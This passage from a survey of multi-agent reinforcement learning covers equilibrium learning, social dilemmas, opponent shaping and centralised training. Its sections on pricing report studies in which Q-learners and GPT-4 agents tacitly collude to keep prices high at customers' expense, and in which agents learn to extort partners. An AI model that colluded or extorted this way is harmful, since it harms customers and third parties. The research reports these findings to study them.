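where t counts its visits to s at that step and β_t is a bonus that encourages exploration of rarely visited states. The agent caps each value at the highest possible remaining reward. To choose actions, it runs a separate *adversarial bandit* algorithm for each state and step. This kind of algorithm keeps regret low even if an opponent changes the rewards from one round to the next. The agent can therefore cope with the others' learning without observing their actions.

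To play the equilibrium after training, the agents combine policies from different training episodes, because the policies from the last episode do not form it. They first draw a past episode at random. In each state, they draw one of their visits to that state before that episode, with recent visits more likely, and use the policies they had at that visit. The episode of that visit then becomes the cutoff for the draw in the next state. The agents all draw the same visits because they share a random seed, and sharing it requires one message before they start. Training itself needs no communication, but every agent must run V-learning and see the full state.

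V-learning needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions available to any agent. For seven agents with six actions each, A is 6, whereas the bounds for earlier methods grew with the number of joint actions, which is 279,936. Reaching a correlated equilibrium takes A times as many episodes. In a zero-sum game with two agents, V-learning reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium even without the shared seed. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) obtains a bound of the same form for games where each agent's reward depends only on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, and leaves correlated and Nash equilibria for future work.

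### Why Nash equilibrium is out of reach in general

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a learning rule *uncoupled* if each agent's policy changes may depend on everyone's current policies and its own payoffs, but not on the other agents' payoffs. It proves that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The theorem covers smooth rules in continuous time and requires small deviations from the equilibrium to decay exponentially. It does not assume that agents try to improve their rewards.

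One proof uses three agents with two actions each. Agent 1 succeeds if its action differs from agent 2's, agent 2 if its action differs from agent 3's, and agent 3 if its action differs from agent 1's. Agent i earns a_i if it succeeds with its first action and 1 if it succeeds with its second. When all a_i are 1, the only equilibrium is for every agent to choose each action with probability 1/2.

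If a₃ rises to 1.1, agent 1 must play its first action with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, to keep agent 3 indifferent, while the other agents stay at 0.5. A rule that converges in this new game must leave agent 1 at rest at 0.524. Agent 1's own payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at rest at 0.524 in the original game, where the equilibrium is 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to every nearby value of a₃ and to all three agents, so near the equilibrium no agent's rule corrects a deviation in its own policy. The growth rates of small deviations add up to the sum of the three agents' self-corrections, which is zero. The growth rates therefore cannot all be negative, so the equilibrium does not attract the policies as required.

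The theorem is consistent with the results for zero-sum and potential games, because knowing that a game belongs to one of these classes gives an agent information about the others' payoffs. In a two-agent zero-sum game, for example, the other agent's payoffs are the negative of its own. The theorem also does not rule out correlated equilibria, which uncoupled rules can reach. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that coordination has to enter through either the equilibrium or the learning rule. In V-learning, it comes from the shared seed.

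Uncoupled rules can do more if they have memory. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that if a game has a Nash equilibrium without randomised actions, players can reach one by experimenting at random and remembering the last two rounds. This is in effect a search, and it could take very long. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes smooth rules with extra internal variables that reach the randomised equilibrium of the 2003 counterexample. The impossibility result therefore depends on the rule having no memory beyond the current policies.

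*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) argues that the more fundamental obstacle is computational. Even with two agents and one state, finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD, and most researchers believe no algorithm solves these problems in polynomial time.

This difficulty also answers a question that V-learning left open: whether the policies that agents use during training already give each agent low regret, so that the shared seed is unnecessary. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that they do not, assuming that PPAD problems are as hard as believed. The results rule out any efficient algorithm for producing a sequence of low-regret policies in which the agents randomise independently:

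| Agents | Policies allowed | Is the game known? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Depend only on the current state | Yes | No polynomial-time algorithm if PPAD ≠ P |
| 3 | May depend on the episode's history | Yes | No polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, under a slightly stronger assumption |
| m | May depend on the episode's history | No | Number of trial runs grows exponentially with m, with no unproven assumption |

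These limits hold even if one central program chooses all the policies. The proofs turn any two-agent payoff table into a Markov game in which a low-regret sequence of policies would yield an approximate Nash equilibrium of the table. V-learning avoids these limits because its output switches between policies from past episodes at every step, so it mixes far more joint policies than the agents used in training.

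This result depends on how regret is defined. Foster and colleagues compare an agent with alternative policies that can use the history of the current episode. Such a policy could infer from an opponent's first moves which of its past policies the opponent is using, and respond accordingly. If the alternatives can depend only on the current state, an algorithm from 2022 does achieve low regret for every agent.

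### Poor equilibria and neural networks

In a two-agent zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so an agent that reaches one has nothing to gain from another. In potential games, equilibria can differ in value, so it matters which one the agents reach. The Stag Hunt has a potential, with Φ = 2 if both hunt hare, 1 if both hunt stag and 0 otherwise. Φ is therefore highest when both hunt hare, which gives each hunter 2, and has only a lower local maximum when both hunt stag, which gives each 4. Hunters that start by choosing at random move towards hare. In the climbing game, Φ is the common reward, but settling on 7 instead of 11 is still consistent with the theorem of Leonardos and colleagues. Convergence to correlated equilibria does not rule out poor outcomes either, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

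The convergence proofs for Markov games in this section also rely on tables, in which an agent can change its behaviour in one state without affecting any other. This is why, if no small change improves a policy, it is a best response. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so a change that helps in one state may hurt in another, and training can stop at a policy that is far from a best response. The proofs also assume that agents see the full state, which Tan's hunters, for example, did not. For deep networks with partial views, one can use these theorems to anticipate what might go wrong or choose which step sizes to try, but they do not guarantee that learning will converge.

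## Cooperation, defection and high prices when interests are mixed

Agents that learn to defect in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma have reached its only equilibrium, yet both earn less than if they had cooperated. They can do better only if they meet again and an agent's current choice affects how the other treats it later.

### Why learning favours defection

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use slightly milder rewards than the version described earlier:

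| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, their expected rewards are

$$V_1 = -2 - p + 2q, \qquad V_2 = -2 - q + 2p$$

When an agent cooperates, it lowers its own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. The gradient of V₁ with respect to p is −1 whatever q is, so agent 1 always learns to cooperate less, and so does agent 2. Both end up at p = q = 0 with a reward of −2, although p = q = 1 would give each −1. Agent 1's benefit from mutual cooperation comes from the term 2q, which it cannot affect by changing p.

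Memory can change this. Suppose the game repeats, and agent 2 cooperates with probability a if agent 1 cooperated in the last round and with probability b if it defected. Cooperating now still costs agent 1 a reward of 1, but it also raises the chance that agent 2 cooperates in the next round by a − b. Cooperation therefore pays if

$$2\gamma\,(a-b) > 1$$

With γ = 0.96, the value that Foerster and colleagues use, a − b must be greater than about 0.52. The strategy *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, so a − b is 1. Cooperating is the best response to it, so two agents that play tit-for-tat are in equilibrium. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, because a − b is then 0.

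Learners still have to find the better equilibrium. If a and b were random numbers between 0 and 1, a − b would exceed 0.52 only about 11 per cent of the time, so defecting earns more against most untrained partners. Once both agents always defect, neither gains by cooperating. Foerster and colleagues had each agent learn five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent gradient learners received an average reward of −1.98 per round, which corresponds to almost constant defection.

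### Dilemmas that take many steps

To cooperate in a Markov game, an agent has to learn a whole policy rather than choose a single move, as it would in a payoff table. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied this difference in two grid games with independent deep Q-learners.

In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Removing a rival earns no direct reward, but it leaves all the apples to the agent that fired. Leibo and colleagues therefore used the rate of firing as their measure of defection. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less when apples were plentiful.

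In *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defection. A larger radius or a larger bonus for joint captures led to more cooperation. Some cooperating wolves met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues trained some policies under conditions that produced cooperation and others under conditions that produced defection. To find out which dilemma each game contained, they matched these policies against each other and entered the average returns in two-by-two tables. In Gathering, most of the tables that showed a dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas and other dilemmas, such as the Stag Hunt.

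The two games can therefore have the same payoff structure, but they did not respond in the same way to changes in the learner:

| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher γ | More defection | More defection |
| Larger replay buffer | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |

Leibo and colleagues explain the last row by which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so a larger network helps agents defect. In Wolfpack, coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone, so a larger network helps agents cooperate. Whether more capable learners are more cooperative therefore depends on the game.

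The agents in the first row chose actions from their current view and had no memory, so they could do little to reward or punish a partner for its earlier actions. Their results therefore need not contradict the repeated dilemma, where cooperation requires a high γ. In Gathering, a higher γ mainly made it more attractive to remove a rival now and collect the apples later.

### Independent learners that set prices

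Two firms with similar products face much the same dilemma. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each can win customers by charging less than the other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let independent Q-learners set the prices in a simulated market. In their main version, the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

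$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{1+e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to produce, so firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93 for each product. If firms could choose only between these two prices, their profits would form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

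| | Firm 2 charges 1.93 | Firm 2 charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 charges 1.93** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **Firm 1 charges 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

The learners chose from 15 prices ranging from just below 1.47 to just above 1.93. They could not communicate and knew nothing about demand. Their state was the pair of prices from the previous period, which let them react to each other, and each Q-table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. They chose prices at random with a probability that fell steadily towards zero, and a session ended once neither learner's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

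Calvano and colleagues measure *profit gain* on a scale from 0 per cent at the one-round equilibrium to 100 per cent at the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. In the combination they examined most closely, it was 85 per cent, so each firm earned about 44 per cent more than in the one-round equilibrium. The gain fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

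High prices alone do not show that the learners cooperate, because the learners might not have discovered that a lower price would increase their profit. Economists usually reserve *collusion* for high prices that firms maintain by punishing price cuts, and call it *tacit* collusion if there is no agreement or communication. To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one learner to cut its price for a single period.

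When one learner was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next period, and both prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. For example, the other learner lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and reduced discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average. After a small forced cut, both learners set even lower prices in the next period, which would be odd if prices were merely drifting back to their old level.

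Learners without memory, which cannot punish defection, made only modest gains. Short-sighted learners did too, with a profit gain of 16 per cent at γ = 0.35. Up to 12 percentage points of that gain could come from rounding the equilibrium price up to the nearest available price.

### Is it really collusion, and would it happen in a market?

With a mid-range learning rate and exploration schedule, prices took about 850,000 periods to settle, or roughly eight years at five minutes per period. Calvano and colleagues point out that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation first. But when they paired each trained learner with a new partner, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered, though not completely, in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance therefore saves time, but most of what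 a learner has learned about coordinating applies only to its old partner.

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) raise a more basic objection to the time scale. The learners are supposed to maximise discounted profit, and with γ = 0.95 a profit 100 periods away counts for only 0.6 per cent of the same profit today. A strategy that raises profit only after hundreds of thousands of periods is worthless by this standard. The published version adds that both firms must start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and available prices, and that the first alternative pricing rule tested earned more. Firms might need an explicit agreement to synchronise their software this closely.

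Den Boer and colleagues also dispute the evidence from forced price cuts. In a simplified market with two prices, they show that non-collusive strategies can produce the same fall and recovery. Many of the high prices in their simulations did not come from collusive equilibria. These results weaken the inference from the price pattern to collusion, but they do not explain why memoryless and short-sighted learners priced so much lower in the original experiment.

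Other critics, including John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, focus on how the algorithm learns about prices other than the one it just charged. Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate only for the price it charged. If it last tried a low price when its rival's price was also low, it may keep underestimating what that price would earn now. Asker and colleagues found that prices fell when the algorithm also estimated, after each period, what the other prices would have earned.

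Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied to this criticism in *Algorithmic collusion* by separating genuine collusion from "spurious" collusion, in which learners miss a chance to earn more. They compared two ways of exploring in a market where two firms sell identical products at a unit cost of 1 and customers pay at most 2. One group of learners explored at random. The other started with Q-values that were far too high, so they tried one price after another as each proved less profitable than its Q-value implied.

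Without memory, the random explorers settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. The learners with inflated starting values stayed well above that, even though they also had no memory and so could not punish price cuts. With memory and a high γ, random explorers earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts. High prices can therefore result from a learning mistake or from a strategy backed by punishment, depending on how the algorithm explores.

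Calvano and colleagues reply that an algorithm can estimate what untried prices would have earned only if someone gives it information about the market, and that genuine collusion still emerged in some of these tests. They concede it is puzzling that their learners also punish *higher* prices, which pose no threat to a rival.

The objection about time may not apply to faster algorithms. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Kevin Frick in which actor-critic learners began to collude much sooner than Q-learners. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) likewise reports that slightly more complex algorithms, which also model the other agents, can overcome common objections. The 2020 experiment shows that separate learners can reach high prices without communicating, but alone it is weak evidence that they would do so in a real market.

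### Pricing by language models

Language models need no training in the market, which removes the objection about time more directly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set each firm's price in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They instructed the model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or who the competitor was. In each period, the model received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its weights never changed, so any adaptation came from this text.

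Within 300 periods, prices were above the one-round equilibrium, by an amount that depended on a few words in the instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The first version led to higher prices and to total profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given that version also answered correctly when asked whether undercutting sells more, so knowledge of the market does not explain the difference.

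The models' notes suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. To test this, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The notes affected prices, but too little for concern about price wars to fully explain the high prices.

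Both firms used GPT-4, an old model, so the result may not generalise. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that studies of algorithmic pricing typically assume identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Fish and colleagues report that their results were similar with GPT-5.2, with random demand, and with firms that use different pricing algorithms, though still in a stylised market. Agents can also avoid competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several goods to sell divided the market among themselves.

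### Who bears the cost

In the hunting examples, cooperation benefits everyone whose interests count, but in a market it can harm customers. If both firms in the market above move from the one-round equilibrium to the monopoly price, their combined profit rises by 0.23 per potential customer, while the average customer loses 0.39 by the standard formula for this model of demand. The outcome that is best for the two learners is therefore worse overall, and a researcher who measured only the agents' rewards would record it as a success.

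Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues point out, so it offers limited protection. Pricing algorithms can also benefit customers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that they make rents respond faster to the market, which can lower rents in a downturn. Fisher also cites models in which better forecasts tempt firms to break a cartel. The harm comes from coordination between sellers, which automated pricing may or may not cause.

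### Shaping how the other agent learns

Unlike independent learning, *opponent shaping* takes into account that the partner is learning, and tries to influence what it learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with an algorithm they call LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent evaluates its policy after the partner's next learning step:

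$$V_1(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

The partner's step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because agent 1's behaviour affects which changes pay off for agent 2. Predicting this step and responding to it would not be enough. The LOLA agent also calculates how the step would change if it changed its own policy. For small steps, its update is approximately

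$$\Delta\theta_1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

where δ and η are step sizes. The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can influence that change.

In the one-round dilemma, the second term is 2 × 0 = 0 because agent 2's gradient is −1 whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 therefore cannot influence agent 2's learning, and LOLA agents defect too. In the repeated game, agent 2's gain from cooperating is 2γ(a − b) − 1, where a and b now describe how agent 1 responds. Agent 1 can make cooperation more attractive by raising a and lowering b, which leads towards tit-for-tat.

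With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17. Mixed pairs are informative as well:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA, ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA, LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

An agent earns more with LOLA than with ordinary learning, whether or not its partner also uses LOLA. A LOLA agent also earns more than a partner that uses ordinary learning, but that partner still earns more than it would if both agents defected.

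Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA with recurrent networks in the *Coin Game*. Two agents, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was of its colour. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were of their own colour. This figure dropped to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate the other agent's parameters from its behaviour instead of reading them directly. Sellers in a market would normally have to estimate them too.

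LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is wrong whenever both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA's extra term can also push agents away from a stable solution that ordinary learners would keep. COLA tries to make the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. According to *LOQA* (2024), another successor, SOS, combines LOLA with a more stable method that has strong convergence guarantees.

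In a second family of methods, an agent treats many of its partner's updates as one long task and learns by trial and error how to influence them, so it needs no formula for the partner's learning step. This works, but Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that it requires one agent to learn slowly while its partner learns fast.

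Weis and colleagues remove this requirement with agents that adapt *in context*, changing their behaviour during a game in response to its history without changing their weights. Each game was 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In half of the games the partner was another learning agent, and in the other half it followed a fixed policy defined by five random probabilities. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they had from its moves.

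Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other, even with an ordinary independent actor-critic method. They fell back into mutual defection if they trained only against each other, or if they knew from the start whom they were playing. Cooperation therefore depended on their having to identify a partner from its behaviour.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained the agents in stages. Agents that faced only fixed policies learned to find the best response within a game. A new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to *extort* it, making cooperation just attractive enough for the partner while keeping most of the benefit. For example, if an agent cooperates 55 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects, the partner's best response is to cooperate steadily when γ is 0.96. The partner then averages −1.9 and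 the extorter −0.55. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could operate in large language models, which already adapt in context and learn from varied behaviour. The evidence so far comes from small networks playing a single two-player game. Cooperation in that game harms nobody because there is no third party, but sellers that learned to cooperate in the same way would keep prices high at their customers' expense.

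## Training separately or together with deep networks

Cooperative agents often learn in a simulator, where an algorithm can read every agent's observations and even the full state. Centralised training uses this access, which the agents lose once they are deployed. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, knows of no formal definition of centralised training and takes it to include the use of anything that is available during learning but not afterwards. Agents that have to learn after deployment, with no simulator and no prior coordination, must train separately.

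### A critic that sees every agent's information

After training, an actor-critic method needs only the actor, so the critic can use information that the agents will not have later. In MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), training repeats three steps:

1. The agents play a batch of episodes. Each actor chooses actions from its own observations.
2. The critic receives the full state, or all the agents' observations joined together, and estimates the return from each step.
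3. The amount by which the actual result exceeded this estimate is the *advantage* A. Each actor uses it to update its policy, as in the actor-critic method described earlier.

Suppose a hunter sees an empty patch of grid while its partner, out of view, is about to grab the prey. A critic with only the hunter's observation predicts a low return, so the catch produces a positive advantage and reinforces whatever the hunter happened to be doing. A critic whose input also includes the partner already predicts the catch, so the hunter's move gets little credit. This solves only part of the credit problem, because both hunters still get a positive advantage when the partner does something unexpectedly good.

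More information can also make the critic worse. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared several critic inputs in StarCraft battles. Joining all agents' observations made the input very long and worked badly, particularly with many agents. The game's own summary of the state was shorter, but it left out details such as an agent's available actions, and critics using it performed worse on the harder maps. The best critics received both the summary and the observation of the agent being evaluated.

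### Building a team value from separate values

Q-learning has no separate critic to centralise, because the agents act on the values themselves. *Value factorisation* therefore builds a team value out of one value per agent. The simplest version, VDN, adds them up. QMIX combines them with a *mixing network* that also receives the state s:

$$Q_{tot}=f_s\big(Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,Q_N(h_N,a_N)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0$$

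Here h_i is what agent i has observed and done so far. Training moves Q_tot towards the team's reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action, and this correction passes back through the mixing network to every agent's own network. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network, and each agent takes the action that has the highest value in its own network.

The second condition makes the mix *monotonic*, meaning that raising one agent's value never lowers the team value. The agents' separate choices therefore form the joint action with the highest Q_tot. For seven agents with six actions each, the algorithm can find that joint action by comparing 42 values instead of 279,936.

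Because its mix is monotonic, QMIX cannot represent a game in which the ranking of an agent's actions depends on what its partner does simultaneously. In the climbing game, a is agent 1's best action if agent 2 plays a, and its worst if agent 2 plays b. If all nine payoffs are weighted equally, the monotonic mix with the smallest squared error gives (c, c) a value of 5 and (a, a) a value of 4.25. The agents then play (c, c) and receive 5 instead of the 11 they would receive for (a, a), so relative overgeneralisation occurs again despite the centralised training.

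The restriction is sometimes harmless. In the common-interest table of north and south, the closest monotonic fit gives one matching pair its correct value of 10 and assigns 3.3 to each of the other three joint actions. Three of the four values are wrong, but the agents still coordinate.

### Independent PPO and the clipped objective

*Independent PPO* (IPPO) gives each agent ordinary PPO, with a critic that sees only that agent's observations. PPO uses each batch of data for several updates, so the policy gradually moves away from the one that collected the data. It corrects for this with the importance weight

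$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{new}(a|o)}{\pi_{old}(a|o)}$$

and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. (This ε is again unrelated to the exploration rate.) Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy grabbed with probability 0.5. If grabbing had a positive advantage, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.6 and is flat beyond that, so this batch provides no reason to go further. If the advantage was negative, the objective is flat below 0.4. The minimum ensures that clipping never blocks a correction. If grabbing was good but its probability has slipped to 0.3, the gradient still pushes it back up.

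With several learners, clipping may also help keep each agent's data usable. The data describe partners that followed their old policies, but they remain roughly valid if all the agents change only a little per batch. However, clipping does not limit the total change over many batches, and small changes multiply across a team. If five agents each make their chosen action 20 per cent more likely, their joint action becomes about 2.5 times as likely.

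Some evidence fits this explanation. In tests with MAPPO, Yu and colleagues found that an ε of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently good final results, whereas values of at least 0.2 often led to worse policies. On difficult maps, 5 or 10 passes over each batch also worked better than 15. They suggest that smaller policy changes reduce non-stationarity, but they measured win rates, not how much the agents' environments changed.

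### The StarCraft results of 2020 and the reply

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested IPPO in StarCraft battles against the game's built-in opponent. They compared its median win rates after 10 million steps with MAPPO figures from an anonymous paper of the same year:

| Map | IPPO (%) | MAPPO (%) |
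|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 8.95 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 |
| 3m | 100 | 99.875 |

They also gave their own program a critic that saw the full state, and it did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps.

To find out why IPPO worked, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed parts of it. Without any clipping, it performed poorly on all six maps they tried. Clipping the policy updates was essential, while clipping the critic's updates helped only on some maps. To test whether clipping helps merely by slowing learning, they also lowered the learning rate of the version without clipping, but this did not produce the same improvement. A low learning rate shrinks every update, whereas clipping mainly limits the large ones, which may be the ones that disrupt the other agents' learning. The ablation rules out slower learning as the explanation, but it doesn't show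 that clipping works by reducing non-stationarity, since clipping also helps agents that learn alone.

The large gap between IPPO and MAPPO did not last. Yu and colleagues trained both for up to 10 million steps, with more careful settings, and reported these median win rates. The ranges for MAPPO cover two versions of the critic's input:

| Map | MAPPO (%) | IPPO (%) | QMIX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
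| corridor | 98.4–100 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 85.9–88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 85.9–93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |

MAPPO's earlier score of 0 on corridor therefore reflects its setup more than a weakness of central critics. The two methods were nearly equal on most maps. MAPPO's lead on 27m_vs_30m, the map with the most agents, suggests that a central critic may matter more in large teams.

Results from the card game Hanabi support the same conclusion. Players see everyone's cards except their own and try to build stacks in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. MAPPO's critic also sees the player's own cards. With two players, MAPPO averaged 23.89 and IPPO 24.00, but with five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO 20.75.

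In both StarCraft studies, all agents shared the parameters of one actor network and one critic network, so each agent's experience trained every other agent's policy. The agents called "independent" in these experiments were therefore not independent in the sense this report uses. The experiments compared a critic that receives one agent's observations with a critic that receives more, and did not test whether agents can do as well if each learns only from its own experience.

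The StarCraft results are also weak evidence about games like the climbing game. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO, too, can fall into relative overgeneralisation in a Stag Hunt with a penalty for failed coordination. The StarCraft maps did not seem to cause this problem, possibly because agents in a battle can coordinate through a series of easier decisions instead of one simultaneous choice.

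### Do the test tasks require coordination?

A high score shows that agents can coordinate under hidden information only if the task requires them to. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked whether 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks require this. They trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without memory, using ten runs per condition and no parameter sharing between agents. If important information is hidden, an agent that remembers earlier observations should do better than one that reacts only to the latest.

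| Benchmark | Scenarios where memory improved returns |
|---|---|
| Particle worlds (simple movement and signalling tasks) | 3 of 3 |
| StarCraft-style battles | 12 of 12 |
| Jointly controlled robot bodies | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original version (a shared kitchen) | 0 of 5 |
| Overcooked, version with hidden information | 0 of 11 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios. In the others, agents without memory did about as well, so a good score there is weak evidence that agents can infer what they cannot see. Memory has little to add in the original Overcooked because nothing is hidden from the agents. In Hanabi a great deal is hidden, so it is more likely that these algorithms failed to learn how to use their memory.

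The StarCraft-style maps pass this test, but an earlier study that Tessera and colleagues cite found that agents could win many of the original maps with a fixed sequence of actions, ignoring their observations. Both findings can be true, because a network with memory can also use that memory to keep track of time.

Tessera and colleagues also tested whether an agent's private history improves predictions of a team-mate's next action when the team-mate's own history is already known. It did in 26 of the 37 scenarios, including 9 of the 11 Overcooked layouts with hidden information but only 1 of the 5 original layouts. The difference between the two sets of Overcooked layouts is more convincing than the total of 26, which chance could inflate. They counted any value above the average for shuffled data, which noise alone would exceed about half the time, and they used the highest value across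 agents and training methods.

Training methods with similar scores can also differ in how well their agents coordinate. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) uses a task in which agents divide up jobs on a grid. If two agents pick the same job, the nearer one gets it and the other idles for a step. The paper compares every pair of training methods in nine versions of the task, giving 276 comparisons. In 121 of them, the two methods' average returns were within 1 per cent of each other, but in 31 per cent of these, one method caused at least twice as much idling as the other. Penalising clashes over jobs during training reduced them by 4 to 22 per cent, depending on the method, and changed the return from the task itself by less than 0.4 per cent.

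### When a central critic helps

Newer comparisons also have no single winner. In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) designed battles in which units see only a cone in front of them. IPPO won more often than MAPPO in three of the eight scenarios. In two of those, each agent could judge its prospects from its own view, so the extra input to MAPPO's central critic was mostly redundant. In two other scenarios, enemies started out of view or hid in bushes, and the central critic estimated returns much more accurately. Across the experiments, larger errors in these estimates were associated with lower returns (correlation −0.82). A central critic therefore seems to help most when the hidden information changes the return an agent should expect.

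Cardei and colleagues report that central training did far worse in a simulated warehouse with four robots, where IPPO averaged 2.7 deliveries per episode and MAPPO only 0.12. MAPPO's robots got in each other's way much less, but mainly because they did little work. In a foraging task with three agents that had a limited view, MAPPO earned more reward than IPPO, so the warehouse result may be specific to that task or to the settings used there.

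*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison without neural networks. Two predators chased two prey on small grids, and each team used either independent Q-learning or one shared table of joint actions. A predator could catch prey alone, so teamwork helped but wasn't necessary. Predators with the joint table coordinated no more than independent ones. However, each predator using the joint table chose its action by averaging over its partner's possible actions, which discards most of the information about joint actions, as Claus and Boutilier had found in repeated games.

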